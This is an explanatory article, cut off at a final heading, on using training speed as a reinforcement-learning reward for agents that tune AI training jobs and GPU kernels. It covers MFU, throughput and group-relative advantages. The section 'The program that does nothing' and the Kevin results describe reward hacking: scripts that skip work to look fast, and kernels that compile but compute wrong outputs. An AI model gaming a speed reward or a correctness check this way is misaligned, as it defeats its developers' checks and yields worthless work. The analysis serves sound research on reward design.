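# Training speed as a reinforcement-learning reward for AI agents that engineer training systems

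## How training speed is measured and turned into a reward

Training speed as a reinforcement-learning reward is a proposal for teaching AI agents to do the engineering behind large AI training jobs. Such a job can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Its engineers judge much of their work by how long one update of the model takes, how much text the machines process per second, and what share of the hardware's arithmetic capacity goes into the model. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts and making the better ones more likely. It has worked best where a program can do the scoring, as with code that has tests or mathematical proofs that software can check. Measurements of training speed look like another score of that kind. If they are, AI developers could train agents on this work early, and those agents would speed up the training of later models.

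The setup involves two training processes. The first is the job that the agent tries to speed up, which is timed to compute the reward. The second is the reinforcement learning that uses this reward to update the agent.

### What happens in a training run

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, the model predicts every token in a set of texts, and a single number, the loss, measures how far its predictions are from the real text. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight slightly to lower the loss, and an optimizer updates all the weights by a small amount. The texts used for one update make up the global batch. This batch is usually too big for the machines to hold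 at once, so they process it in smaller microbatches and add up the gradients.

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication on GPUs (graphics processors), and one GPU is not enough. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill some 140 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 80. Gradients and the optimizer's own records take up several times more. So engineers split the work, usually in several ways at once:

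- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch, and the groups then average their gradients.
- Tensor parallelism cuts individual weight matrices into slices, so that several GPUs each compute part of the same multiplication.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different GPUs, which hand their results on as stations on an assembly line do.
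- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), and it spreads those experts over the GPUs.

Every way of splitting the work across GPUs adds overhead. Tensor parallelism requires GPUs to exchange results within every layer, and expert parallelism sends tokens back and forth across the network. Pipeline parallelism leaves GPUs idle while the pipeline fills and drains. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and m microbatches, GPUs are idle for (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time. With eight stages, that is 47% for eight microbatches and about 10% for 64.

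Memory is the other constraint. Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and computing them again when the backward pass needs them, which adds arithmetic. Offload frees GPU memory by keeping data, typically the optimizer's records, in the host computer's main memory, but transferring the data takes time. Speed also depends on the choice of kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU. Several kernels of quite different speed may exist for the same operation.

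Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the configuration that sets all of this for a job its recipe. In *ATTUNE*, their system at Amazon, an AI agent tunes recipes. The choices affect one another. Turning recomputation off reduces arithmetic but may use up the memory; a deeper pipeline can fix that but adds idle time. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes one such compromise, with two pipeline stages and the experts spread over four GPUs. Each node, or server, in that cluster held four GPUs, so most of the expert traffic stayed within a node.

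### What each measure counts

Step time is the number of seconds one weight update takes. The update can't happen until every GPU finishes, so the slowest GPU determines the step time. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, tells its customers to log step time separately for each process because an average hides a single slow one. Step time doesn't account for how much text was processed in the step, so halving the global batch roughly halves the step time.

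Throughput solves this problem. It is the number of tokens in the global batch divided by the step time and the number of GPUs. Fan and colleagues discard the first steps of a run because they include start-up and compilation. They then divide total tokens by total time, so that short steps do not count more than long ones. Throughput depends heavily on model size, so it can't be used to compare training a model with 8 billion weights to training one with 70 billion. Per-GPU figures can also be misleading about when a job will finish. On one of Amazon's production models, the tuned recipe raised throughput per GPU 3.9-fold but used half as many GPUs, so the whole job ran about twice as fast.

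Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) corrects for the size of the model and the strength of the hardware. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication, and every GPU has a published peak number of them per second. The definition is:

MFU = (FLOPs per token × tokens per second per GPU) ÷ peak FLOPs per second

It goes back to the 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates PaLM's count of the FLOPs per token as 6N + 12LHQT, where N is the number of weights, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads, Q the size of each head and T the length of the text in tokens. The 6N term counts two operations per weight in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and four in the backward pass, which needs gradients for both the weights and their inputs. The 12LHQT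 term covers attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, and it grows with the length of the text.

MFU deliberately excludes recomputation. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines model FLOPs as the operations required for one forward and one backward pass, regardless of implementation. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts every operation the GPUs execute. If a recipe recomputes the whole forward pass, training takes 8 FLOPs per weight and token instead of 6, so HFU is a third higher than MFU although the model learns no faster. With a form of recomputation that adds much less computation, the same paper reported 56.3% MFU and 57.0% HFU on a model with a trillion weights. HFU is a flawed target for tuning because redundant work raises it.

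The "GPU utilization" figure in monitoring tools is a poor guide to training speed. According to CoreWeave's documentation, it is the share of time in which at least one kernel is running. A GPU that runs one tiny kernel after another can therefore show high utilization while doing little useful arithmetic.

These measures describe a job while it runs, but large jobs also stop. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a 21.9-day pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs. Its goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that contribute to the final model, was 77.0%. The job recovered 103 times, taking a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first resumed step, and rolling back to the last saved checkpoint also discarded the steps since then. Goodput was 92.3% over the last fifth of the steps, after engineers had changed how often they saved checkpoints and how they detected bad hardware,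 among other things.

Goodput counts even slow steps as productive time. After each restart, the Beam job took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal MFU. This slowdown shows up in MFU, which was 21% in steady running and 18% averaged over all executed steps. Multiplying 18% by 77% suggests that about 14% of the cluster's peak arithmetic went into the finished model.

A job that learns nothing can do well on all of these measures. Some throughput benchmarks use mock tokens, since GPUs take the same time to process them as real ones. Time to a target loss does account for learning. It is the number of hours until the loss falls to a level set in advance, and the industry benchmark MLPerf uses a similar rule. However, measuring it requires training for most of that time, and the result also depends on things like the learning rate that have little to do with systems engineering.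 Two models with equal loss can also differ in what they can do.

What counts as a good MFU depends mostly on the model. CoreWeave puts well-tuned pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, near 40%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), gives 35–50% as the range people consider healthy, but reports that training jobs on a group of the company's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. Mixture-of-experts models, of which Beam is one, tend to have a lower MFU because they spend time routing tokens to experts as well as doing matrix arithmetic. *EngGPT2* reports about 31% on the older A100 GPU, and Fan and colleagues measured 7.2% on GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion weights, and only 9.7% after tuning it. An MFU of 20% may therefore be poor for one job and respectable for another, so a reward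 based on absolute MFU would mostly reflect which job the agent happened to get. Comparing each job with its own starting recipe avoids this problem.

### One run, four percentages

People fill in the MFU formula differently, and a run from the ATTUNE paper shows how much this matters. Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 64 H100s with NVIDIA's benchmark recipe. Each step processed 128 rows of 8,192 tokens, or 1,048,576 tokens, at 801.2 tokens per second per GPU. The 64 GPUs together therefore processed about 51,277 tokens per second, and a step took about 20.4 seconds.

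The MFU calculation starts with Llama-3.1-70B's weights. There are about 69.5 billion without the input embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers and needs no multiplication. At six FLOPs per weight, each token takes 417 billion FLOPs. The model has 80 layers and a width (H × Q) of 8,192, so PaLM's attention term adds 12 × 80 × 8,192 × 8,192, or about 64 billion. But each token attends only to those before it, so about half of the attention arithmetic is unnecessary, and good kernels skip it. Fan and colleagues count only the necessary half ("causal" attention), which brings the total to 449 billion FLOPs per token. At 801.2 tokens per second, this is 360 trillion FLOPs per second. The H100's peak at 16-bit precision is 989 trillion, so the MFU is 36.4%.

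| FLOPs counted per token | Peak used (trillion FLOPs per second) | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 989 (dense) | 33.8% |
| Weights and causal attention | 989 (dense) | 36.4% |
| Weights and full attention | 989 (dense) | 39.0% |
| Weights and causal attention | 1,979 (sparse) | 18.2% |

All four rows describe the same run at the same speed. The value in the last row is low because it is based on the peak that NVIDIA lists in its data sheets for matrices with a fixed pattern of zeros. That peak is twice the dense one, and ordinary training cannot use it. CoreWeave warns customers to use the dense figure.

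Published MFU figures differ in which operations they count. Reflection AI leaves attention out of its FLOP count, which made a difference of about 2% in Beam's pretraining. It reports an MFU of 13.7% for a later stage of training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for one at 512,000. Attention requires more computation per token as texts get longer, so leaving it out may explain part of that drop. Reflection AI cautions against treating such differences as differences in efficiency until the FLOPs are counted the same way.

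The peak is also a speed that no job reaches. Pedersen and colleagues calculate it for the H100 as 132 processing units × 4,096 operations per unit per clock cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second, or 989 trillion operations per second. But the chip slows its clock when it gets hot or draws too much power. During one long matrix multiplication, they saw the clock average 1.35 billion cycles per second. At that rate, a GPU that never paused would reach about 74% of the peak.

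### When MFU and throughput disagree

None of this affects comparisons between recipes for the same job. Keeping the model and text length the same fixes the FLOPs per token, and keeping the hardware and precision the same fixes the peak. MFU is then throughput multiplied by a constant, so recipes rank in the same order by either measure. When Fan and colleagues' agent found a faster recipe for the Llama job, throughput rose from 801.2 to 1,012.5 and MFU from 36.4% to 46.0%, both increases of 26%.

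MFU is hard to compare across numerical precisions because it depends on which precision's peak is used. GPUs calculate faster with shorter numbers, and on NVIDIA's GB200 each halving of the length, from 16 bits to 8 to 4, doubles the theoretical peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared recipes for an 8-billion-weight model on that GPU. The 16-bit recipe ran at 18,812 tokens per second per GPU and the fastest 4-bit recipe at 37,877. Measured against the 16-bit peak, MFU doubles along with throughput, from 43.6% to 87.7%. The paper notes that MFU calculated this way can exceed 100%. Measured against the 4-bit peak, which is four times as high, the fastest recipe's MFU is about 22%, half the 16-bit recipe's figure, although it trains twice as fast.

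That last figure is a little unfair, because some of the work stayed in 16 bits. For jobs that mix precisions, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak, which is the total FLOPs divided by the time the hardware would need if it ran each part at the peak for that part's precision. They also saw MFU rise on a 6,144-GPU run when its engineers sometimes switched from mixed precision to pure 16-bit for debugging. Throughput stayed about the same, but the peak in the denominator fell.

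Papers do not agree on which hardware peak to use when calculating MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) and Fan and colleagues use the peak for the precision of the job. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training infrastructure, always uses the 16-bit peak. Fan and colleagues list an 8-bit job on Llama-3.1-405B at 22.2%, which would be about 44% under CCL-Bench's method.

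If the agent can change the numerical precision, a reward based on MFU calculated against each format's own peak can favor going back to a slower format. A reward based on throughput avoids this problem. However, neither metric measures how lower precision affects learning. The fastest 4-bit recipe ended its run with a training loss 6.5% higher than that of the 16-bit recipe.

### Checking the count against the hardware

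MFU is also accurate only if the FLOPs were counted correctly, and Pedersen and colleagues tested how often they are. They estimated utilization by multiplying two readings from the GPU: the share of clock cycles in which its matrix-multiplication circuits are busy, and its current clock speed as a fraction of the maximum. This requires no knowledge of the model. On isolated matrix multiplications, the estimate was within 1 to 3 percentage points of the true value. It is closer to HFU than to MFU because it includes recomputation and padding as well as useful work.

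The researchers then compared this estimate with the MFU that 608 production training jobs at NVIDIA had reported in August and September 2025. The averages were 25.0% and 25.1%, but agreement on individual jobs was moderate, with a correlation of 0.53. The researchers traced the largest gaps to two errors in the training framework's FLOP count. In one, a mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54.3%, seemingly among the best on the clusters, while the hardware estimate was 25.6%. The model compressed its data to a quarter of the width before sending it to the experts, but the framework had counted the experts at full width. With the right count, the MFU was 18.5%. In the other, a model had several kinds of layer, but the framework counted the FLOPs for all of them as if they were one kind. This gave an MFU of 24.5%, while the hardware estimate was 15.6%.

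Excluding the 82 affected jobs raises the correlation to 0.78, the figure in the paper's abstract. This is defensible, since the researchers had found the cause. But their conclusion that large gaps consistently come from wrong FLOP counts seems too strong, because about one in six of the remaining jobs still differed by more than ten points, and the study explains only the cases it examined. The study does show that the MFU on a dashboard can be wrong by a factor of three without anyone noticing.

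A wrong count does little harm when an agent tunes one fixed model, because it multiplies every recipe's score by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. It does more harm when someone compares scores across models or uses them to decide which job most needs work.

### From a measurement to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is a language model acting as an agent, and its weights determine how likely it is to take each possible next action given what it has seen so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The agent might read a recipe and the log of a previous run, change some settings, launch a short test run, and submit a final recipe. A program then times that recipe and converts the result into a number, the reward. This is called a verifiable reward because no human or learned judge is involved. Finally,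 a weight update makes the actions in good rollouts more likely and those in bad rollouts less likely.

"Good" needs a standard of comparison. A common choice, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as part of a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is to let the agent attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts with each other. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

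Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) ÷ s

where rᵢ is the reward of that attempt, r̄ the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. Some versions leave out the division by s. The update then pushes up the probability of every action in a rollout in proportion to Aᵢ, or down if Aᵢ is negative.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the Llama job, and the reward is throughput relative to the starting recipe. One attempt changes nothing that matters (1.00), one gains 10% (1.10), one gains 26% (1.26), and one runs out of memory and crashes (0). The mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the advantages are +0.32, +0.53, +0.85 and −1.70. The attempt that achieved nothing is reinforced because the crash lowers the mean. An agent with this reward mostly learns not to crash while crashes are frequent.

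Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce exactly the same advantages as 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. So as long as the model, hardware and precision are fixed, how FLOPs are counted doesn't affect what the agent learns. Throughput, MFU with causal attention, MFU with full attention and MFU relative to the sparse peak all produce the same advantages.

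Step time ranks recipes in the same order as throughput, but because the two are inversely proportional, an attempt can be better than average on one and worse than average on the other. For example, if three attempts take 40, 20 and 10 seconds per step on the same batch and the same GPUs, the mean step time is 23.3 seconds. The 20-second attempt is faster than that, so the update reinforces it. Measured by throughput relative to the 20-second attempt, the three score 0.5, 1 and 2. The mean is 1.17, so the update discourages the 20-second attempt. Rewarding throughput puts more weight on rare large gains, while penalizing step time puts more weight on avoiding very slow recipes.

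A measurement can also guide an agent without changing its weights. The measurement then serves as a search score, and the agent, or a program around it, tries many candidates and keeps the fastest. Fan and colleagues use throughput this way. Their agent runs on an existing commercial model. It carries lessons from one job to the next only as written notes, which a person reviews before they enter the shared catalog.

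## The argument for speed as a verifiable reward

The case for training agents on this reward has five premises:

1. A program can check whether a change makes training faster.
2. A program can check that the change breaks nothing.
3. Each check is cheap enough for many thousands of trials.
4. Reinforcement learning on such checks produces skill that carries over to new tasks.
5. Skill shown on small tests carries over to frontier runs, the largest training jobs of the leading AI developers.

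If all five premises hold, training-systems engineering is an earlier target for automation than work that meets them less well, such as choosing a research direction, which no program can score.

Premise 4 is unnecessary if the goal is only to make one job run faster. A search over recipes, like the one at Amazon, succeeds once it finds a faster recipe for that job. Reinforcement learning is worthwhile only if the trained agent also does better on jobs it hasn't seen, and it takes many trials. For example, in *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write GPU kernels. In each round, the model worked on eight tasks, made 16 parallel attempts at each, and wrote four successive versions per attempt, which produced 512 kernels to check per round and about 20,000 over the 40 rounds of training.

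### The Berkeley case for cheap and reliable checks

A group at UC Berkeley has published the fullest case for premises 1 to 3. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that AI is particularly well suited to research on the performance of computer systems such as networks, databases and schedulers. In their method, a language model proposes a piece of code, a program runs it on fixed workloads and scores it, and some of the earlier versions go into the prompt for the next round. They give four reasons why this should work:

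- It is easy to verify that a change improves performance. Researchers run the system on representative workloads and compare it with a baseline.
- Faster solutions usually preserve correctness, or at least a program can easily check whether they do. A load balancer has to schedule every task, and a router has to forward every packet.
- The code that has to change is often small, such as the core logic of a scheduler, so people can read it and spot mistakes.
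- Researchers often have simulators, which keep each evaluation cheap even when the search is wasteful. Each of the paper's case studies took a few hours and cost at most several tens of dollars.

The first reason applies to training jobs almost unchanged, but the second is weaker. A program can check a router packet by packet, but there is no comparable rule for checking that a training job has produced a good model. Cheng and colleagues say that their method needs problems where it is easy to tell whether two solutions produce the same outputs. They give rewriting database queries as a counterexample, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is equivalent to the original, though some kinds of rewrite provably are. Changes to a training recipe are similarly mixed. Moving layers to different GPUs leaves the mathematics of a weight update the same apart from rounding,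 while lowering the numerical precision changes it.

The third reason may not favor training jobs, although a recipe can be even shorter than the core of a scheduler. A one-line change to a recipe can affect memory, network traffic and idle time at once, and Cheng and colleagues say their method works best on parts isolated from the rest of the system.

The fourth reason is the most problematic. The paper concedes that it is hard to build simulators that are accurate and use little compute, and so does its December sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The sequel's simulator for database transactions saves compute by assuming that every operation takes one unit of time. That may be good enough for finding an order in which transactions rarely conflict, but it would be useless for tuning a training job, because the engineer wants to reduce the differences in time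 between operations. More accurate shortcuts exist. For example, *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026) projects a large cluster's throughput before anyone measures it.

Both Berkeley papers also describe large-scale training as a poor fit. A search may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations. Cheng and colleagues estimate that if each one takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars, the search can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. So the best published case for premises 1 to 3 excludes the jobs that the conclusion is mainly about.

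Such a bill would be prohibitive for most university groups. But a developer that cuts 10% off the duration of a $50 million run saves about $5 million, so it could spend several hundred thousand dollars on the search and still come out well ahead. Those savings can justify a search on one important job, but reinforcement learning needs many different jobs to practice on, each with its own bill. Cheng and colleagues never update the weights of their language models, so their case provides no evidence on premise 4.

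### Verifiability as a predictor of progress

The Berkeley case rests on a more general idea, that AI progresses fastest where results are easy to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) starts from the observation that some problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the results can be checked. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the score has little noise, and solutions can be ranked by quality.

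Training speed meets some of these criteria well. Throughput gives each solution a graded score, and engineers will mostly agree that faster is better if nothing else changes. But measuring it is slow, because a single step of the Llama-3.1-70B job in the previous section took about 20 seconds, and a usable measurement needs start-up time and several steps. Running many checks at once is also expensive when each one occupies 64 GPUs. By low noise, Wei means that the score is as tightly correlated with the quality of the solution as possible, so noise includes both timing fluctuations and the possibility that a faster recipe trains a worse model. The speed of a single kernel meets most of the criteria better because the kernel runs on one GPU, usually in well under a second.

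Verifier's law is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measured relationship. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without most of the properties he associates with easy verification would be unlikely to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that verifiability is now the best predictor of whether AI will automate a task, because AI can practice what it can verify. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Progress on other tasks, he writes, has to come from "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed", or from weaker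 methods like imitation.

That last remark matters for premises 4 and 5 because nobody can afford to practice on a frontier run thousands of times. By Karpathy's criteria, the skill of speeding one up therefore has to come from generalization. Verifiability supports the argument for small tests, but without separate evidence, we can only hope that the skill transfers to frontier runs.

### A proof checker, a test suite and a stopwatch

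Proponents often mention speed alongside code and mathematics, where reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards has worked. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, classes running and testing code with checking a proof in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. In both cases, checking a solution takes less work than finding it. But the checks differ in other ways that affect what an agent learns.

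| | Proof checker | Unit-test suite | Stopwatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary or graded? | Binary | Binary per test; the share of tests passed is graded | Graded |
| Does a pass guarantee the goal? | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one | Only for the cases tested | No |
| Is the best possible score known? | Yes | Yes | Only an upper limit |
| Does a repeat give the same answer? | Yes | Usually | Only approximately |

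Speed does better than pass/fail tests on the first property. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a programming task and all of them pass the tests. If the reward depends only on passing, every reward equals the group's mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the reward includes running time, the faster attempts still earn higher rewards. Baronio and colleagues draw the same distinction between kernel optimization, where speedup is a continuous goal, and tasks that only require passing tests or producing an acceptable proof.

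The theory of proof systems has a standard, called soundness, for judging whether passing a check guarantees that the goal was met. An MIT lecture defines a verifier as sound if even a lying prover cannot get it to accept an incorrect claim, except with some small probability. The lying prover is a good model of an agent in reinforcement learning, because the updates reinforce whatever scores well, honest or not. A working proof checker meets this standard, although people can still give it the wrong theorem. A test suite has no such bound on the probability of accepting an incorrect program. Alperen Keles, who has written on the limits of verification, points out that tests check only the facts somebody chose to state, and he doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. A program's running time contains no information about whether the program did its work.

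The third property has both an advantage and a drawback. The hardware's peak sets a ceiling on training speed, but nobody knows how close to it a given job can get. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an MFU above 40% as a target for training, but this is a rule of thumb, not a known optimum. Some kernel benchmarks estimate the best possible speed. AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for AI developers, describes a talk in which the company Recursive reported its kernel results relative to such an estimate. Without a known maximum, an agent can keep earning higher rewards long after it would have passed every test in a suite. But if its progress stops, the developers can't tell whether it has reached the limit or is stuck.

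Speed measurements aren't perfectly repeatable, because timing the same recipe twice gives slightly different numbers. When scores vary, Cheng and colleagues recommend taking the median of several evaluations. Every check then takes more compute, so measurement noise also counts against premise 3.

### The program that does nothing

A training script that returns immediately without training the model would appear faster than any script that does train it. If it ended a step of the Llama job after one millisecond, the measured throughput would be 16.4 million tokens per second per GPU, about 20,000 times the real figure.

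A program could easily reject this script, since its speed implies an MFU above 700,000%. But a limit on MFU catches only physically impossible speeds. A script that skipped every tenth layer would run roughly 10% faster and look well tuned.

Speed is therefore a verifiable reward only in combination with correctness. Baronio and colleagues built this into the score for each kernel:

S = 0.3 × correct + (baseline time ÷ kernel time) × correct

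Here "correct" is 1 if the kernel's output matches that of a reference program on random inputs, and 0 otherwise. A correct kernel that matches the baseline's speed scores 1.3, and one that is twice as fast scores 2.3. A kernel that does nothing scores 0 however fast it is. Fan and colleagues keep correctness and speed separate when they tune whole training jobs. They rank recipes by throughput and ship the fastest one only if it also passes two checks.

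Multiplying speed by correctness requires a more reliable correctness check than ordinary programming tasks do, because an attempt that fools the check can earn far more than an honest solution, rather than the same amount as with a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose the crash among the four attempts at the Llama job in the previous section is replaced by a recipe that skips most of the work, passes the check and scores 5. The rewards are then 1.00, 1.10, 1.26 and 5.00, with a mean of 2.09. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the honest ones get −0.65, −0.59 and −0.49, so the update discourages all three honest attempts, including the one that found a real 26% gain. Missing one cheat in a thousand may be tolerable when the reward is pass or fail, but a speed reward gives the agent a strong incentive to find that cheat.

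Another way to combine speed and correctness is to reward the time to a target loss. Training speedruns, which are contests to train a small model to a set loss fastest, use this measure, and a script that does nothing never reaches the target. In the talk *the era of (auto) research* (2026), Elie Bakouch says that speedruns are probably a good environment for training AI agents, with a positive reward for beating the last record. Some speedruns let contestants change the model's architecture or optimizer, so an agent trained on those would learn some machine-learning research along with systems engineering. The drawback of rewarding time to a target loss is that each check takes a lot of compute.

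### Early or late

People use "infrastructure work" loosely, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. Participants in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2024) distinguished building prototypes from optimizing performance. Infrastructure work also includes finding out why jobs crash, and throughput is a poor measure of that.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states the early view most clearly. The company considers its Claude models strong at carrying out specified tasks and at working out how to reach a given goal, but still far behind people at choosing goals. Its example of a task with a goal and metric fixed in advance is making training faster. Anthropic asks each new model to take code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

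Anthropic also responds to the objection that choosing what to work on matters most. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that if AI did this, each researcher could steer far more work. This is a reasonable argument that automating such work would matter, but it doesn't address whether correctness checks that suffice for a small model would also suffice for a frontier run.

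Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a similar view in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), where he treats a GPU kernel written by one of the company's models as a hint of broader automation of AI research and development. Generalizing from one kernel to AI research assumes premises 4 and 5. Clark and Anthropic are also not independent sources, and both have a commercial interest because Anthropic sells the models in question.

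In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety organization Redwood Research expects much stronger AI performance in the short term on software tasks that are very large and fairly difficult but easy and cheap to verify. Kernel work fits this description. Tuning a job on thousands of GPUs may be easy to verify in principle, but the verification is expensive. Greenblatt puts the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%, and calls these guesses unstable.

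More doubtful commentators mostly accept that speed is measurable but see other difficulties. Tejas Bhakta, in the talk *Autoresearch for Kernels* (2026), describes automated kernel search as good at picking sizes and tuning parameters but bad at novel ideas and unusual tricks. His formula for beating hand-tuned kernels lists ideas separately from the search and the verifiable goal. If he is right, agents will be able to tune existing recipes well before they can invent new ways to split up a model. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a reply to Karpathy, raises the broader doubt that verification might be harder than training the models.

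*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* offers a different explanation for why coding agents came first. It argues that the AI industry is small, can't have many priorities, and has chosen to automate its own engineering. If so, infrastructure work could come early because AI developers want it so much, even if its rewards are mediocre. But the essay also argues that AI research will be automated gradually, because developers are already working on it constantly. A new reward based on speed would add to that effort, so there would be less reason to expect it to cause a sudden jump.

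Some of the Berkeley researchers' reasons for leaving out large-scale training will probably hold longer than others. In the sequel, Cheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty with changes that span several modules to the models' limited context length and limited ability to reason across many files. Both were weaknesses of 2025 models, and newer models have already reduced them. The cost of evaluation will probably remain a problem for longer, because a better agent can get by with fewer tests but can't make each test on a thousand GPUs cheaper.

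## Reinforcement learning on kernel speed

Most of the evidence for premise 4, that reinforcement learning on speed produces skill that carries over to new tasks, comes from kernels, which take little compute to test and time. Since 2025, several groups have used kernel timings to update the weights of language models.

The groups discussed here all test their models on KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task is a short program in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and the model must write GPU code that produces the same output faster. Level 1 contains 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, Level 2 contains 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 contains 50 whole neural networks. Sequences allow fusion, where one kernel performs several operations without writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reading them back.

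These papers calculate speedup by dividing the running time of the PyTorch program by that of the model's version, so anything below 1× is a slowdown. The baseline varies between papers. It can be PyTorch's eager mode, which runs one operation after another, or torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, which first looks for operations to fuse and so often leaves less room for further speedup.

### One training loop, step by step

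Baronio and colleagues built Kevin from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They trained it on 180 tasks from Levels 1 and 2 and timed its kernels on NVIDIA's H200 GPU. One attempt at a task runs as follows:

1. The model receives the PyTorch program and has to replace it with code in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs.
2. It reasons at length, then writes a kernel and a short summary of what it changed.
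3. A program checks the format and gives zero to any answer that still calls PyTorch's own operations.
4. The program compiles the kernel and checks its output against that of the PyTorch program.
5. If the outputs match, the program times the kernel and applies the formula from the previous section, 0.3 plus the speedup over eager PyTorch.
6. The kernel, the summary and the test results go into the next prompt, and the model writes an improved version. Each attempt has four of these turns.

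The model's full reasoning stays out of the next prompt, because it would fill 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns.

The training then has to share credit among the four versions. A kernel that fails may still contain the idea that makes the next one fast. Baronio and colleagues first tried giving each version its own score, which gave no credit to such failures, and then giving every version the best score of the attempt, which ignored what each turn had contributed. They settled on a discounted sum. The reward of version t is

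Rₜ = rₜ + 0.4 rₜ₊₁ + 0.4² rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the score of each version. Suppose the first version doesn't compile (0), the second is correct but half as fast as PyTorch (0.8), the third gives wrong outputs (0) and the fourth runs twice as fast as PyTorch (2.3). The rewards are then 0.47, 1.17, 0.92 and 2.30. The broken third version earns more than the second version's own score, because a very good kernel followed it.

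Each version is a separate training example, and the update compares that version's reward with the mean reward of all 64 versions written for the same task.

The researchers also trained a version of the model that wrote only one kernel per attempt. Its reward stopped rising within 50 steps. Many of its kernels scored zero because of a single syntax error. When the researchers gave partial credit for code that compiled, the model produced kernels that compiled but computed the wrong thing.

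### Correctness improved more than speed

Baronio and colleagues tested Kevin on 100 tasks that were not in its training set. Taking the best of 128 kernels per task (16 attempts with eight versions each), training raised the share of tasks with a correct kernel from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup from 0.53× to 1.10×. For an average attempt, the speedup rose from 0.08× to 0.40×, with failures counted as zero, and the share of correct attempts rose from 11% to 46%. Dividing the speedup by the share of correct attempts gives the average speedup among correct attempts, which rose from about 0.7× to 0.87×, so most of the fivefold gain came from writing correct kernels more often.

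Training over several turns did help with speed. The single-turn model also solved 82% of the tasks, but its mean speedup was 0.85×. Kevin reached 1.10× when it generated its 128 kernels as 16 attempts of eight versions each, but only 0.65× when it generated them as 128 independent attempts.

GPT-5 shows a similar pattern. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how Makora, a company that sells automated kernel writing, trained OpenAI's model on 1,000 problems with H100 GPUs. The model wrote in Triton, a Python-like language that handles many low-level details of the GPU. On 264 tasks from an extended KernelBench, with one attempt each, correctness rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share of tasks on which the model beat torch.compile rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. The average speedup of its correct kernels went from 0.73× to 0.81×, so a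 typical kernel was still slower than what the compiler produces for free. (This is a geometric mean, in which a kernel at 2× and one at 0.5× cancel out.)

The Makora researchers give two explanations. The first is that their reward put little weight on speed, and the second is that the trained model solved harder tasks, where there was less speed to gain. The results fit the second explanation. The share of correct kernels that beat the compiler fell from 34% before training to 28% afterwards, which means the newly solved tasks rarely produced fast kernels. But the weight on speed mattered in other experiments.

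### Lazy optimization

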